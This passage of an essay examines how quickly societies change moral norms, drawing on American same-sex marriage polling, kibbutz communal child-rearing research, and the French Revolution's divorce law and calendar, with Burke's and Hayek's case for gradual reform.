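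Conventions can also spread harmful practices quickly. Mackie describes how infibulation, in which women cut away a girl's external genitals and close most of the wound, became universal in the Sudanese town of Nyertete within 20 years of its introduction. Families in the area adopted it to make their daughters more marriageable to higher-status newcomers. Infibulation spread about as fast as Dingxian gave up foot-binding, but its spread made the harm harder to recognise and correct. As Chinese families stopped binding, their neighbours had more healthy girls to compare with their own daughters. In Nyertete, uncut girls became rarer until women had no one to compare themselves with and took their injuries to be normal.

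## American opinion on same-sex marriage

Americans answered the same questions about same-sex marriage for decades while opinion was changing, which makes this the best-measured fast moral change on record. Nobody polled the mothers of Dingxian while they were giving up foot-binding. The polling company Gallup first asked in March 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, and 27 percent of adults said yes. In Gallup's full series (2026), support was 42 percent in 2004 and 53 percent, its first majority, in May 2011. It was 60 percent in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and it peaked at 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, a rise of 44 points in 26 years.

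*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) reports that in the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who agreed that homosexual couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. It compares this change with changes in all 483 attitudes that the survey had measured at least three times over at least ten years, and in 187 more from a long-running election survey. None had changed more, or more quickly. By contrast, support for letting a poor woman have an abortion if she could not afford more children fell only from 48.9 to 43.9 percent over 44 years.

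Measured support depends on how pollsters ask. In March 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage without first asking other questions about gay rights, and 33 percent said yes. Two months later, it asked those other questions first, and 42 percent said yes. Gallup lists the two kinds of poll separately, so the long trend mostly compares polls of the same kind.

Support has since fallen six points, to 65 percent in May 2026. Chance alone could produce a drop nearly that large between two polls of about a thousand people, but support has fallen three years running. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) traces most of the decline to Republicans, whose support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent. Support fell six points among independents, to 67 percent, and stayed at 87 percent among Democrats.

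Republican support therefore fell by more than four points a year, while national support had risen by less than two. Some of the fall may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican. A second survey, by PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and values, also gives a milder picture, at least up to 2024. *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* found 50 percent of Republicans in favour that year, up from 35 percent in 2014.

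### Separating changed minds from new generations

The usual way to separate generational replacement from changed minds, which Firebaugh set out in 1989, is to pool many years of surveys and calculate two slopes. One is the difference in support between people born a year apart who answer the same survey. The other is the yearly rise in support among people born in the same year.

Suppose that, over 20 years of surveys, each later year of birth adds half a point of support, and that people born in any given year become one point more supportive every year. Over the same 20 years, the average respondent's year of birth moves from 1950 to 1962. The two contributions are then:

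- generational replacement: 12 years × 0.5 points = 6 points
- change within birth groups: 20 years × 1 point = 20 points

Support rises by 26 points, and replacement accounts for a little under a quarter of it.

The sociologist Dawn Baunach studied responses to the General Social Survey's marriage question in papers of 2011 and 2012, and attributed only about a third of the change to younger generations replacing older ones. In a 2013 interview with the public radio station KCUR, she said that 72 percent of people had disapproved of same-sex marriage in 1988 and that disapproval had almost halved by 2010. In her 2012 paper, she also examined whether opinion had changed because the groups that favour same-sex marriage had grown as a share of the population. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* (2014), she concluded that most of the change was a general cultural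 shift across such groups.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to a question with a longer history, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. They split the change into three periods, with these results in percentage points:

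| Period | Generational replacement | Change within birth groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

Generational replacement never contributed much more than half a point a year. At that pace, the 44-point rise Gallup recorded would have taken over 80 years, so it could only have happened as fast as it did because people changed their minds. Older people changed their minds too. Among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, support for same-sex marriage rose from 17 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2013.

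Firebaugh's method follows birth groups, not individuals, and cannot fully separate the effects of ageing from those of the historical period. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) provides better evidence because it followed the same people from 2008 to 2016. It links their growing support to more contact with gay men and lesbians, declining religiosity and rising education. Kranjac and Wagmiller point out that Kiley and Vaisey, whose work suggests that adults seldom change their views permanently, found an important exception in attitudes to gay and lesbian people.

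The shift in American opinion on same-sex marriage weakens the objection that AI could not change human values quickly. Adults can change their values within twenty years, though this example is the most extreme of several hundred.

### Personal contact and moral arguments

Rosenfeld finds that Americans of all ages began to support gay rights more in 1992, after a long trend the other way. He gives two main reasons. The first is that Bill Clinton campaigned for president that year on promises to gay voters, whereas leading politicians had previously been uniformly hostile. The second is that many more gay people came out during the 1990s, so other Americans learned that some of their friends and relatives were gay.

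In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked supporters of same-sex marriage who had once opposed it why they had changed their minds. About a third said they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. So only a minority described anything like deliberation, although getting to know someone gay can also give a person reasons to reconsider.

Arguments play a larger part in a theory that Pontus Strimling and colleagues published in 2019 to explain why opinion moves quickly on some moral issues and slowly on others. They studied 74 issues using 44 years of American polling and found that an opinion gained ground faster the better people could justify it by appealing to harm and fairness. Strimling says in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* that opinion moves more slowly on euthanasia than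 on gay rights because both sides of the euthanasia debate have powerful arguments of this kind.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) ask participants to answer a moral question yes or no, and then to tick on a list the arguments that support their own answer and the ones they expect opponents to use. If 50 percent tick "someone is denied his or her rights" as a reason to allow same-sex marriage and 10 percent tick it as a reason to forbid it, the difference is 0.4. An opinion's "argument advantage" is the average difference over all the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and can range from −1 to 1.

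The theory assumes that nearly everyone responds to appeals to fairness and liberty, while appeals to authority, loyalty and purity move only conservatives. The usual case for same-sex marriage relies on fairness and liberty, and the case against it relies on purity and authority. Liberals who change sides will therefore mostly become supporters. Conservatives respond to arguments from both sides, but as supporters become more numerous, conservatives hear the case for same-sex marriage more often and come to support it too.

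Strimling and colleagues also estimate the speed. On their figures, an opinion with an advantage of 0.3 gains about 7.5 percent a year in the number of supporters for each opponent. That would carry it from 27 to 71 percent in 26 years, just as in the Gallup polls. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, not their measurement for same-sex marriage.)

The researchers published forecasts before seeing the next round of the General Social Survey. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 percent of 60 opinions, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but explained only 13 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. Both results improved when the researchers left out 14 items connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, a choice they made after seeing the data. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues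 then found that argument advantage also predicted change across 33 issues in surveys from 94 societies.

It is less clear whether arguments work on individuals as the theory assumes. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested arguments on nine issues with 375 people and found some support for this assumption, but earlier experiments had mixed results. Research after state votes on same-sex marriage found that appeals to rights mostly failed to persuade voters, who responded instead to the message that loving families deserve support.

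The theory also doesn't easily explain why acceptance of gay relationships barely moved between 1973 and 1990. If the arguments for acceptance were as strong then as later, it should have grown steadily. The most likely explanation is that most people seldom heard those arguments. In the theory's mathematical model, the rate of change is proportional to how often people encounter an argument for the other side, so doubling that frequency would halve the time needed. If that is right, this kind of change requires a certain number of conversations rather than a certain number of years, and AI systems can supply a great many conversations.

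### Attitudes that people do not report

Survey answers can also change because people learn what it is polite to say. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji therefore also tracked implicit attitudes, which are associations that people show without stating them. Volunteers on the Project Implicit website sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when "straight" is paired with "good" and "gay" with "bad" than when the pairs are swapped, they have an implicit preference for straight people.

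*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019) compares six attitudes using 4.4 million tests from American volunteers. Between 2007 and 2016, volunteers' openly reported preference for straight people fell by 49 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Implicit Attitudes Can Change Over the Long Term*. Reported bias against overweight people fell by only 15 percent. A 2022 sequel, also titled *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, extended the series to 2020 and 7.1 million tests. Implicit bias had hardly changed for age, disability or body weight, but it had fallen by 26 percent for race and 65 percent for sexuality, so the change on sexuality went beyond what people openly reported.

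At that point the researchers' statistical models forecast that implicit bias on sexuality would fall by a further 44 percent by the end of 2024. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) found from 2.5 million new tests that it rose by 9 percent instead. The score had fallen from 0.31 in 2007 to 0.11, and the increase took it only to 0.12.

Some groups changed more than the average. Conservatives' openly stated preference for straight people grew by about a third in four years, while liberals moved further the other way. Bias also rose faster among the young than among the old. The volunteers were not a representative sample of the country, although the researchers weighted the results to keep the mix of respondents constant. In Gallup's representative 2026 poll, support for same-sex marriage was still much higher among people under 35 (78 percent)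 than among people 55 and over (52 percent). But younger generations may not keep increasing overall support as reliably as they once did.

### When the clock should start

Americans were arguing about homosexuality before Gallup began to ask them about same-sex marriage. In the 1950s, lawyers drafting a model criminal code for the states proposed to stop punishing private sex between consenting adults. In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended the same for men in England and Wales, and in 1961 Illinois became the first American state to do so. The demand for marriage came later. Two men in Minnesota sued for a marriage licence and lost in the state's supreme court in 1971. The public debate over marriage took shape from 1989, when the writer Andrew Sullivan made a conservative case for gay marriage in *The New Republic* and Denmark became the first country to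 register same-sex partnerships.

How long the change took depends on which of these dates one counts from:

| Starting point | Years until Gallup's first majority in 2011 |
|---|---|
| 1957: the Wolfenden committee reports | 54 |
| 1971: the Minnesota couple lose their case | 40 |
| 1989: Sullivan publishes his essay | 22 |
| 1996: Gallup first asks about marriage | 15 |

The argument for counting from 1989 is that decriminalisation and marriage are separate questions. A person can think gay sex should be legal and still oppose same-sex marriage. Counted from 1989, the change in opinion is encouraging for anyone who worries about speed, because a large country took up a new moral question, argued about it in courts, legislatures and families, and reached a majority in little more than twenty years.

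But the arguments about marriage depended on the earlier ones. It was hard for campaigners to ask a state to marry couples it could still prosecute for having sex, and some states kept their sodomy laws until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2003. Gay activists also needed time to decide what they wanted. Some thought marriage was patriarchal or a means of social control, and others thought laws against discrimination were more urgent. By the time most Americans considered the question, a small minority had been working out the answers for decades. Even this change, known for its speed, therefore took about half a century from the first arguments to majority support. A society with only twenty years would have had to work out the answers while the wider public was already considering the question.

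Much of the half-century was delay rather than deliberation, because most Americans knew nobody who was openly gay and heard only one side. People had the time to deliberate long before they used it, just as the arguments against foot-binding existed long before they became tied to national honour and began to have much effect. Meanwhile, gay people could go to prison or lose their jobs. Starting the conversation earlier might have shortened the wait without making anyone think less carefully, but gay people could not easily start it while coming out was so dangerous.

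The last part of the period was more useful because the public could check opponents' predictions of harm to marriage and children against places that had already legalized same-sex marriage. Same-sex couples began marrying in Massachusetts in 2004, eleven years before the Supreme Court's ruling, and by 2014 they could marry in 17 states and 17 countries. The Society Pages suggests that the worst predictions lost credibility as no clear evidence of harm appeared. There had still been little time to judge effects on children, since those born to the first couples married in Massachusetts were only about eleven when the Court ruled. However, same-sex couples had been raising children without marriage for much longer.

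States also differed in who had decided to legalise same-sex marriage. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a study that found that anti-gay feeling rose after the Supreme Court's national ruling in some states that had not legalised it themselves. People there had lived through the same years of debate as everyone else, but many of their states had voted to ban same-sex marriage, and the Court had overruled them.

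## Kibbutz child-rearing and the time an experiment in living takes

People can judge some norms only after the children who grew up under them have become adults. One of the best-documented cases is that of Israel's kibbutzim, villages whose members traditionally owned everything together. For decades most kibbutz children slept in shared houses away from their parents, and researchers studied them as infants, as schoolchildren and as adults.

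### Testing a way of life by living it

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of living, provided they do not injure others. In the third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, he reasoned that people are fallible and most of what they take for truth is only half true, so it is useful to have different opinions. For the same reason, he thought it useful to have "different experiments of living", so that people can find out in practice what each way of life is worth.

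Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, explains how people can test a conception of the good, a general view of what makes life worthwhile, by living according to it. Her model case is Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) notes in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure was the only good and that one pleasure was better than another only if it was greater. Mill started Greek at three and worked for Bentham's reforms in his teens. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms succeeded, realised that he would not, and became depressed. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Bentham's view could not explain the breakdown or the recovery. Mill's later view, that some pleasures are higher because people find dignity or beauty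 in them, could explain both, and Anderson counts this in its favour.

This experiment took some seventeen years, from the first Greek lessons to the breakdown, and had only one subject. Mill could not check whether a boy with the same father and timetable but a different philosophy would also have broken down. Anderson later extended her approach from single lives to whole societies in work on the emancipation of slaves. A society has more people to compare, but it may not meet Mill's condition. Kibbutz children, for example, had to live with the results of an experiment that adults chose.

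### The children's houses

Young Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe founded the first kibbutz in 1910, and most of the others followed in the 1930s and 1940s. In *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) write that the founders disliked the families they came from, in which wives depended on their husbands for money and parents had absolute authority over their children. On the kibbutz, the community would feed, clothe and educate every child, so that women could work alongside men and men could become affectionate fathers instead of stern ones. The founders also hoped that children who grew up in a group would be less individualistic and readier to share property. There was also a practical reason, since in the early settlements the children slept in the only brick building while the adults lived in tents.

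Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after 12 to 18 infants, fed them on a strict schedule and limited their parents' visits. Older children slept three or four to a room in the same house where they ate, washed and played. Their parents saw them in the afternoon and evening, put them to bed and left. Two watchwomen then looked after every child under 12 on the kibbutz, making rounds and listening through intercoms. The watchwomen changed every week, so a baby who woke up crying might see someone it barely knew. None of the 183 societies in a worldwide sample had infants sleep away from their parents.

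Kibbutzim kept adjusting the system. After the psychologist John Bowlby warned in 1951 about separating infants from their mothers, they gradually extended maternity leave from six weeks to three or four months and made the groups smaller. In the early 1960s they introduced a daily visit by mothers, which people jokingly called the "love hour". From the 1970s, newborns stayed at home until their mothers' leave ended. These changes made the experiment harder to interpret, because by the time researchers could interview adults raised under it, babies were growing up under different rules.

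A few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home, and some members of the others were voicing doubts by the 1950s. Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues (2019), in *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence*, contacted 264 kibbutzim and found that they had closed their children's houses between 1952 and 1997. Nearly 80 percent of kibbutz children born in 1975 started life in a children's house, compared with 25 percent of those born in 1985 and almost none by 1991. Closures peaked in 1991, when 14 percent of the kibbutzim closed their houses amid fears that a Scud rocket could hit a house full of children during the Gulf War.

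By 1994 only 3 of Israel's 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping. Baram, near the Lebanese border, was the last to give it up, and its members voted 134 to 27 to end it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*. The news agency JTA reported that Baram's 80 children moved home more than a year after the decision, because their parents' houses needed extra rooms and residents wanted time to adapt.

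### What researchers learned about the children

The clearest evidence about infants came when the practice had almost disappeared. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) studied 48 kibbutz infants aged 14 to 22 months. All spent their days in infants' houses, but 23 also slept there and 25 slept at home. The researchers used the Strange Situation, a standard test in which a mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes and then comes back. A securely attached infant is somewhat upset when she leaves and calms down when she returns. An ambivalent infant wants contact with her but also resists it.

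Eighty percent of the infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 percent of those who slept communally. All the others were ambivalent. When the researchers added a newer category for disorganised infants, the secure shares fell to 60 and 26 percent. Sagi and colleagues think the communal infants had learned to expect inconsistent care, because their mothers responded to them by day and were absent at night.

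The study did not assign infants to sleeping arrangements at random, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The researchers found no difference in the infants' temperament, the quality of their daytime care or how their mothers played with them, and the people who scored the tests did not know where each infant slept. But Aviezer and colleagues point out that the choice of sleeping arrangement had long been linked to ideology, and that both parents and caregivers were more permissive where children slept at home. The groups were also so small that three more secure infants in the communal group would have raised its share of secure infants to 61 percent.

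It is less clear whether the nights in the children's houses affected people as adults. The psychologist Albert Rabin tested kibbutz children in the 1950s and, with Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, interviewed them again twenty years later. They had done as well in education and work as people from similar villages where families lived together, and were much like them as spouses, but showed some signs of finding it harder to form intimate friendships. A 2010 review, *A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz*, reports that objective studies find negligible differences, while interviews and case studies find lasting harm, especially among women. The case studies often come from therapy, so they probably overrepresent unhappy people. But a test of achievement could easily miss the kind of harm that people describe to a therapist.

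Ebenstein and colleagues had far more data, on 36,369 people born on kibbutzim between 1974 and 1993. On average, starting life in a children's house made almost no difference to whether a child later qualified for higher education, but the effect varied with the parents' schooling. In their statistical model, starting life in a children's house made a child about 5 percentage points more likely to qualify if the parents each had 10 years of schooling, and about 5 points less likely if they each had 18. The houses therefore made children's prospects more equal, as the founders had hoped, partly at the expense of children with well-educated parents.

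The founders' hopes for women mostly failed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 78*, the economist Ran Abramitzky says that the caregivers were always women and that women ended up mainly in service jobs. People could have seen this in any year from the work rota, without waiting for a generation to grow up.

### Why the parents took their children home

Researchers disagree about how much research contributed to the end of communal sleeping. Ebenstein and colleagues write that psychological studies provoked a backlash and helped bring the practice to an end. Abramitzky attributes the change mainly to parents, who felt it was unnatural for their children to grow up in another house. He compares the children's houses to summer camp, which some children love and more sensitive ones want to leave. Aviezer and colleagues describe a combination of causes: kibbutzim became rich enough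 to build bigger family homes, younger members cared less about ideology, and women frustrated with the work open to them invested more in motherhood and led the campaign for change.

The dates suggest that research played a small part in the final decision. The first study to apply the full Strange Situation classification to kibbutz infants came out in 1985, when most kibbutz babies already slept at home. Earlier results were mixed. Rabin had found that kibbutz infants lagged in development but caught up by age ten, while another researcher with a larger sample found no lag. Bowlby's warnings did change how kibbutzim cared for infants, but communal sleeping continued for decades afterward.

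Economics does not explain the timing well either. Ebenstein and colleagues found no significant link between a kibbutz's wealth and the year it closed its children's house. This is weak evidence because their wealth figures date from 2001, after all the closures. But Aviezer and colleagues also report that kibbutzim kept moving children home in the 1980s even when they had to borrow heavily to enlarge family homes.

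That leaves the parents' wishes, which were partly a response to evidence. Nearly all kibbutz children born in the 1950s and 1960s grew up in children's houses, so many of the parents who voted in the 1970s and 1980s must have slept in one themselves and had the first-hand knowledge that Mill thought experiments would provide. They also had other motives. The Independent's *It worked, but there's simply less idealism around now* quotes Ofra Yechieli, who grew up in Baram's children's house and was content there. She thought television had brought the outside world into the kibbutz, and that people do not like to be different. She also said that Baram's older children, who had no vote, wanted to stay.

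Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002) conclude in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* that communal sleeping was bound to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. If they are right, people can eventually abandon a bad norm that conflicts with their needs, even without conclusive research. But in the kibbutzim this took several generations and depended on parents being able to outvote the people who defended the system.

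### The minimum learning time of a norm

A society that wants to learn from its experience has to wait for the results of a norm, compare them with the results of an alternative, and then change its practice. The minimum learning time is the sum of these three periods:

*minimum learning time = feedback delay + time to compare groups + time to revise*

Suppose the effects of an upbringing show after 20 years, researchers need 3 years to compare the people raised that way with others, and families need 2 years to change what they do. One cycle then takes 25 years, so four fit into a century. A decade is too short for even one cycle, because the oldest children would be only ten. The table shows how the number of cycles depends on which effects people need to see. The times are illustrative, and the last row assumes that comparing and revising take no time.

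| Effects that people wait for | Feedback delay | Comparing and revising | Full cycles in 100 years | Full cycles in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' attachment | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 | 1 |
| The children's adult lives | 20 years | 5 years | 4 | 0 |
| The adult lives of their own children | 45 years | 5 years | 2 | 0 |
| The children's adult lives | 20 years | 0 years | 5 | 0 |

The third row matters because people's upbringing can affect how they later behave as parents. Aviezer and colleagues describe a study of 45 kibbutz mothers and their infants. It compared how each mother remembered her own childhood attachments with how her infant was attached to her. The two matched in 76 percent of pairs where infants slept at home but in only 40 percent where they slept communally, so the usual link between generations appeared weaker among the communal sleepers.

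Real societies usually take longer than the minimum. Kibbutz members were voicing doubts in the 1950s, but most of the children's houses did not close until the 1970s and 1980s.

A society can adopt, judge and abandon a norm much sooner when its effects appear quickly. The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks in January 1920 and repealed the ban in December 1933. Within a few years Americans could see smuggling, illegal bars, bribed policemen and deaths from poisoned liquor, and any adult could compare this with life before the ban, so most of the time before repeal went on argument and politics. Once Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, the states approved it in under ten months. The evidence was only part of the reason, since governments in the Great Depression also badly wanted the tax revenue from alcohol.

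Even quick feedback is useless if people forget it. In *On Liberty*, Mill discussed an earlier ban on alcohol, which Maine had adopted in 1851 and other states had copied. Several of them, including Maine, had already repealed their laws because they could not enforce them. Sixty years after Mill wrote, Americans tried the same ban nationwide. Defenders of tradition, who see it as stored experience, could fairly cite this as a case where people didn't draw on that experience.

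### What AI could shorten

Better data, simulation and AI analysis would shorten the part of the wait spent on comparison. Ebenstein and colleagues had to ask hundreds of kibbutzim for their closing dates and combine records from several government ministries, and Sagi and colleagues scored their videotapes by eye. AI systems could do much of this work in hours. They could also search old records for people who had already tried something similar. If such people exist, the feedback delay may be over, because their children have already grown up.

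The time needed to revise would shrink less. Machines might build bedrooms faster than Baram's builders did, and AI could draft new rules overnight, but Baram's residents also wanted time to get used to the change.

To shorten the feedback delay, researchers would have to predict adult lives from early signs, and the kibbutz studies show how difficult it is to choose the right ones. When researchers followed up one group of kibbutz infants at age five, secure attachment to the caregiver predicted the abilities they measured, including empathy and independence, but secure attachment to the mother predicted none of them. Researchers who had tested only the bond with the mother would have missed the relationship that predicted those abilities. To find out which early signs matter, researchers have to follow some children to adulthood, and signs that worked for one upbringing may fail for a new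 one.

Simulation has a similar limitation, because a simulated child can behave only as existing data and theory imply. No society in the worldwide sample had infants sleep away from their parents, so the founders of the kibbutzim had little data. But kibbutz educators believed that psychoanalysis supported communal sleeping, because sleeping apart from their parents would spare children the conflicts of the Oedipus complex. A simulation based on that theory would probably have predicted that children would do well in the children's houses. A better theory might have predicted problems, but people find out which theory is better partly by watching real children grow up.

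AI could still help a good deal. Some harms show at once, such as a baby crying at night with only a near-stranger to comfort it, and an AI system that detected them could prompt parents to act within weeks. Simulations could also rule out some bad ideas before anyone tried them on a child. The full wait is necessary only for effects that are slow to appear or that nobody has thought to look for, but people cannot be sure in advance that a new way of raising children has no such effects.

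### Variety and control groups

Variety can partly make up for a lack of time. If a hundred villages split evenly among four kinds of upbringing, they can learn about all four in 25 years, while a society that tried them one after another would need a century. If one of the four is harmful, only a quarter of the villages' children grow up with it. The first results still take 25 years, though, and villages that start at the same time cannot learn from one another's results before they choose.

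Researchers also need suitable groups to compare. In the 1985 study, 59 percent of communally sleeping kibbutz infants were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75 percent of infants in Israeli city day care. The difference could have come from communal sleeping or from the long days that kibbutz infants spent with caregivers, about nine hours a day, six days a week. But kibbutz infants who slept at home spent just as long in the infants' houses, and 80 percent of them were secure, which suggested that communal sleeping was the problem. Without this comparison, parents might have given up good day care unnecessarily, or changed the daytime care and kept communal sleeping.

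The slow and uneven end of communal sleeping was useful for the same reason. Each kibbutz closed its children's house on its own date, so Ebenstein and colleagues could compare children born a few years apart in the same village, some of whom had started life in a children's house and others at home. If all the kibbutzim had closed their houses in the same month, differences between older and younger children could just as well have come from new schools, the economic crisis of the 1980s or the arrival of television.

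## The French Revolution and the case for gradual reform

Each kibbutz closed its children's house on its own date, but the legislators of revolutionary France changed the rules of marriage and the length of the week for some 28 million people at once. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, had warned in 1790 that reformers who worked on this scale would throw away knowledge that no planner had. He is a founding figure of gradualism, the view that social and moral change should normally come in small steps that people can check. The divorce law of 1792 and the republican calendar of 1793 are a fair test of his argument because he published it before the revolutionaries adopted either.

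### The divorce law of 1792

Before the Revolution, unhappy French couples could separate but not divorce. Philosophers had attacked this rule for decades and argued about how divorce would affect children, but the public took little interest. Of the thousands of lists of grievances that communities wrote for the king in 1789, only three asked for divorce, according to Veillon's *Le divorce en France du Code civil de 1804* (2006). Most deputies were still wary of it in early 1792. Then foreign armies invaded, the monarchy fell in August, and many deputies came to favour a break with the old order in every area of life, some from conviction and some under popular pressure. The Legislative Assembly legalised divorce on 20 September, just before the Convention replaced it.

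A couple could now divorce by mutual consent, and either spouse could end the marriage alone by alleging incompatibility. The law also listed seven specific grounds, including cruelty, insanity and two years' desertion. A "family tribunal" of relatives or friends tried to reconcile the couple or checked the grounds, and a registrar then pronounced the divorce, with no judge involved at any stage. The Convention shortened the waiting periods further in December 1793 and April 1794.

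Few people in the countryside used the law, but Paris had one divorce for every three marriages in 1793. The numbers alarmed the revolutionaries, especially because most of the divorcing couples had married only recently. In August 1795 they suspended the shorter waiting periods. In 1797, for cases where a spouse alleged incompatibility, they lengthened the wait after a last attempt at reconciliation from eight days to six months. The legislators corrected the law quickly, but they relied on the one result they could see quickly, the number of divorces. They would have needed much longer to learn how divorced people and their children fared.

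Later governments went much further:

| Year | What French law allowed |
|---|---|
| 1792 | Divorce by mutual consent, for incompatibility, or on seven specific grounds |
| 1804 | Divorce by mutual consent under strict conditions, or on three specific grounds |
| 1816 | No divorce |
| 1884 | Divorce on three specific grounds |
| 1975 | Divorce by mutual consent, after long separation, or for fault |

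Under Napoleon's Civil Code of 1804, couples who agreed to divorce needed their parents' permission, had to give half their property to their children and could not remarry for three years. A husband could divorce his wife for any affair, but she could divorce him for adultery only if he kept his mistress in the family home. According to Plott's *Divorce and Women in France*, there were roughly a tenth as many divorces under the new rules as before.

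Louis de Bonald, the royalist who proposed the abolition of divorce in 1816, had already condemned it in print in 1796, when the oldest children born under the law of 1792 were about four. By 1816 those children were in their early twenties, and people could just have begun to see how they had turned out, but Bonald and his allies wanted to return the Catholic Church to the place it had held before 1789. For most of the following century, French politicians treated divorce as a symbol of the Revolution, and its legal fate depended more on who was in power than on anything people had learned about its effects.

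### The republican calendar

The Convention replaced the traditional calendar in the autumn of 1793. The new calendar had twelve 30-day months, each divided into three ten-day weeks, with five or six extra days at the end of the year. It suited the revolutionaries' preference for decimal units and removed Sundays and saints' days from public life. Workers now had 36 regular days of rest a year, plus the extra days, instead of 52 Sundays. People had also scheduled church services and market days by the seven-day week, and merchants now had to convert every date when they wrote abroad.

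Many people continued to observe Sunday. In the late 1790s the government tried to make them observe the tenth day instead, with limited success. Napoleon then made peace with the Church, officials went back to resting on Sundays in 1802, and the calendar lapsed at the end of 1805.

The calendar supports Burke up to a point, since its designers overlooked much of what the old week did for people. But any labourer could have told the deputies that nine days is a long time to work without rest. Complaints began almost at once, yet the calendar lasted twelve years because the people who suffered from it could not repeal it.

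Other sudden reforms lasted. The revolutionaries introduced the metric system in 1795, and although French shopkeepers resisted it for decades, most of the world now uses it. Burke ridiculed a plan to cut France into 81 square departments, which he thought would split the country into separate republics. The deputies gave up the squares and followed many of the old provincial boundaries, a compromise he might have approved of. Most of the departments they created in 1790 still exist.

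### Burke's argument

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke argues at great length and with much abuse of the revolutionaries, but his case for slow reform can be put in five premises:

1. A change in morals or government often shows its real effects late, and its early effects can mislead.
2. Judging such a change therefore takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime.
3. Practices that have served people tolerably well for a long time preserve the experience of many generations.
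4. Reformers who replace these practices with a plan lose that experience and have only their own reasoning to go on.
5. Reformers who amend them slowly keep most of the experience and can watch the effect of each step before taking the next.

Burke concludes that reformers should normally repair what they have inherited. He imagines a critic objecting that this could take many years, and replies, "Without question it might; and it ought."

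The first premise describes feedback delay, and the kibbutz studies support it. The third premise is much more controversial. Burke thought that each person's stock of reason was small and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He therefore defended what he called prejudice, meaning opinions that people inherit rather than work out for themselves.

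Burke's reputation rose after the revolutionaries executed the king in 1793 and killed tens of thousands in the Terror. But the Terror is weak evidence for the third premise, because France was also in a civil war and at war with most of its neighbours.

### How a practice can hold knowledge

Burke did not fully explain how customs come to reflect experience if nobody designed them to. The economist Friedrich Hayek offered an explanation in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books. Different groups follow different rules, mostly without knowing what the rules do for them. Groups whose rules suit their conditions prosper and then grow or attract imitators, while other groups decline. Over time, the surviving rules come to reflect the results of many trials that no one remembers.

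This process requires several groups with different rules, and conditions that stay similar for long enough to show which rules work. Hayek wanted customs to be able to change. He preferred rules that people enforce by disapproval to rules that the state enforces by law, because an individual can break a custom, put up with the disapproval and perhaps show everyone else something better.

In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which people learn by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book helps only a reader who already knows something about cooking. Planners who study an institution's written rules therefore miss part of what its members know. If the members stop using this practical knowledge for a generation, it may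 disappear because nobody will be left to teach it.

The best-known modern example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil partly because they contain cyanide, which keeps pests away. Eating them for years without proper preparation can paralyse the legs and damage the thyroid. According to an extract in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the rest to stand for two more days before they use it. American peoples who have lived on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning.

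*Cassavas*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Henrich's hypothetical example of a mother who tries skipping the slower steps. She finds that a much shorter method also removes the bitter taste and frees hours for other work. Her family falls ill years or decades later, when she has little reason to suspect the food. Henrich calls the steps "causally opaque", meaning that no one can easily work out what each is for.

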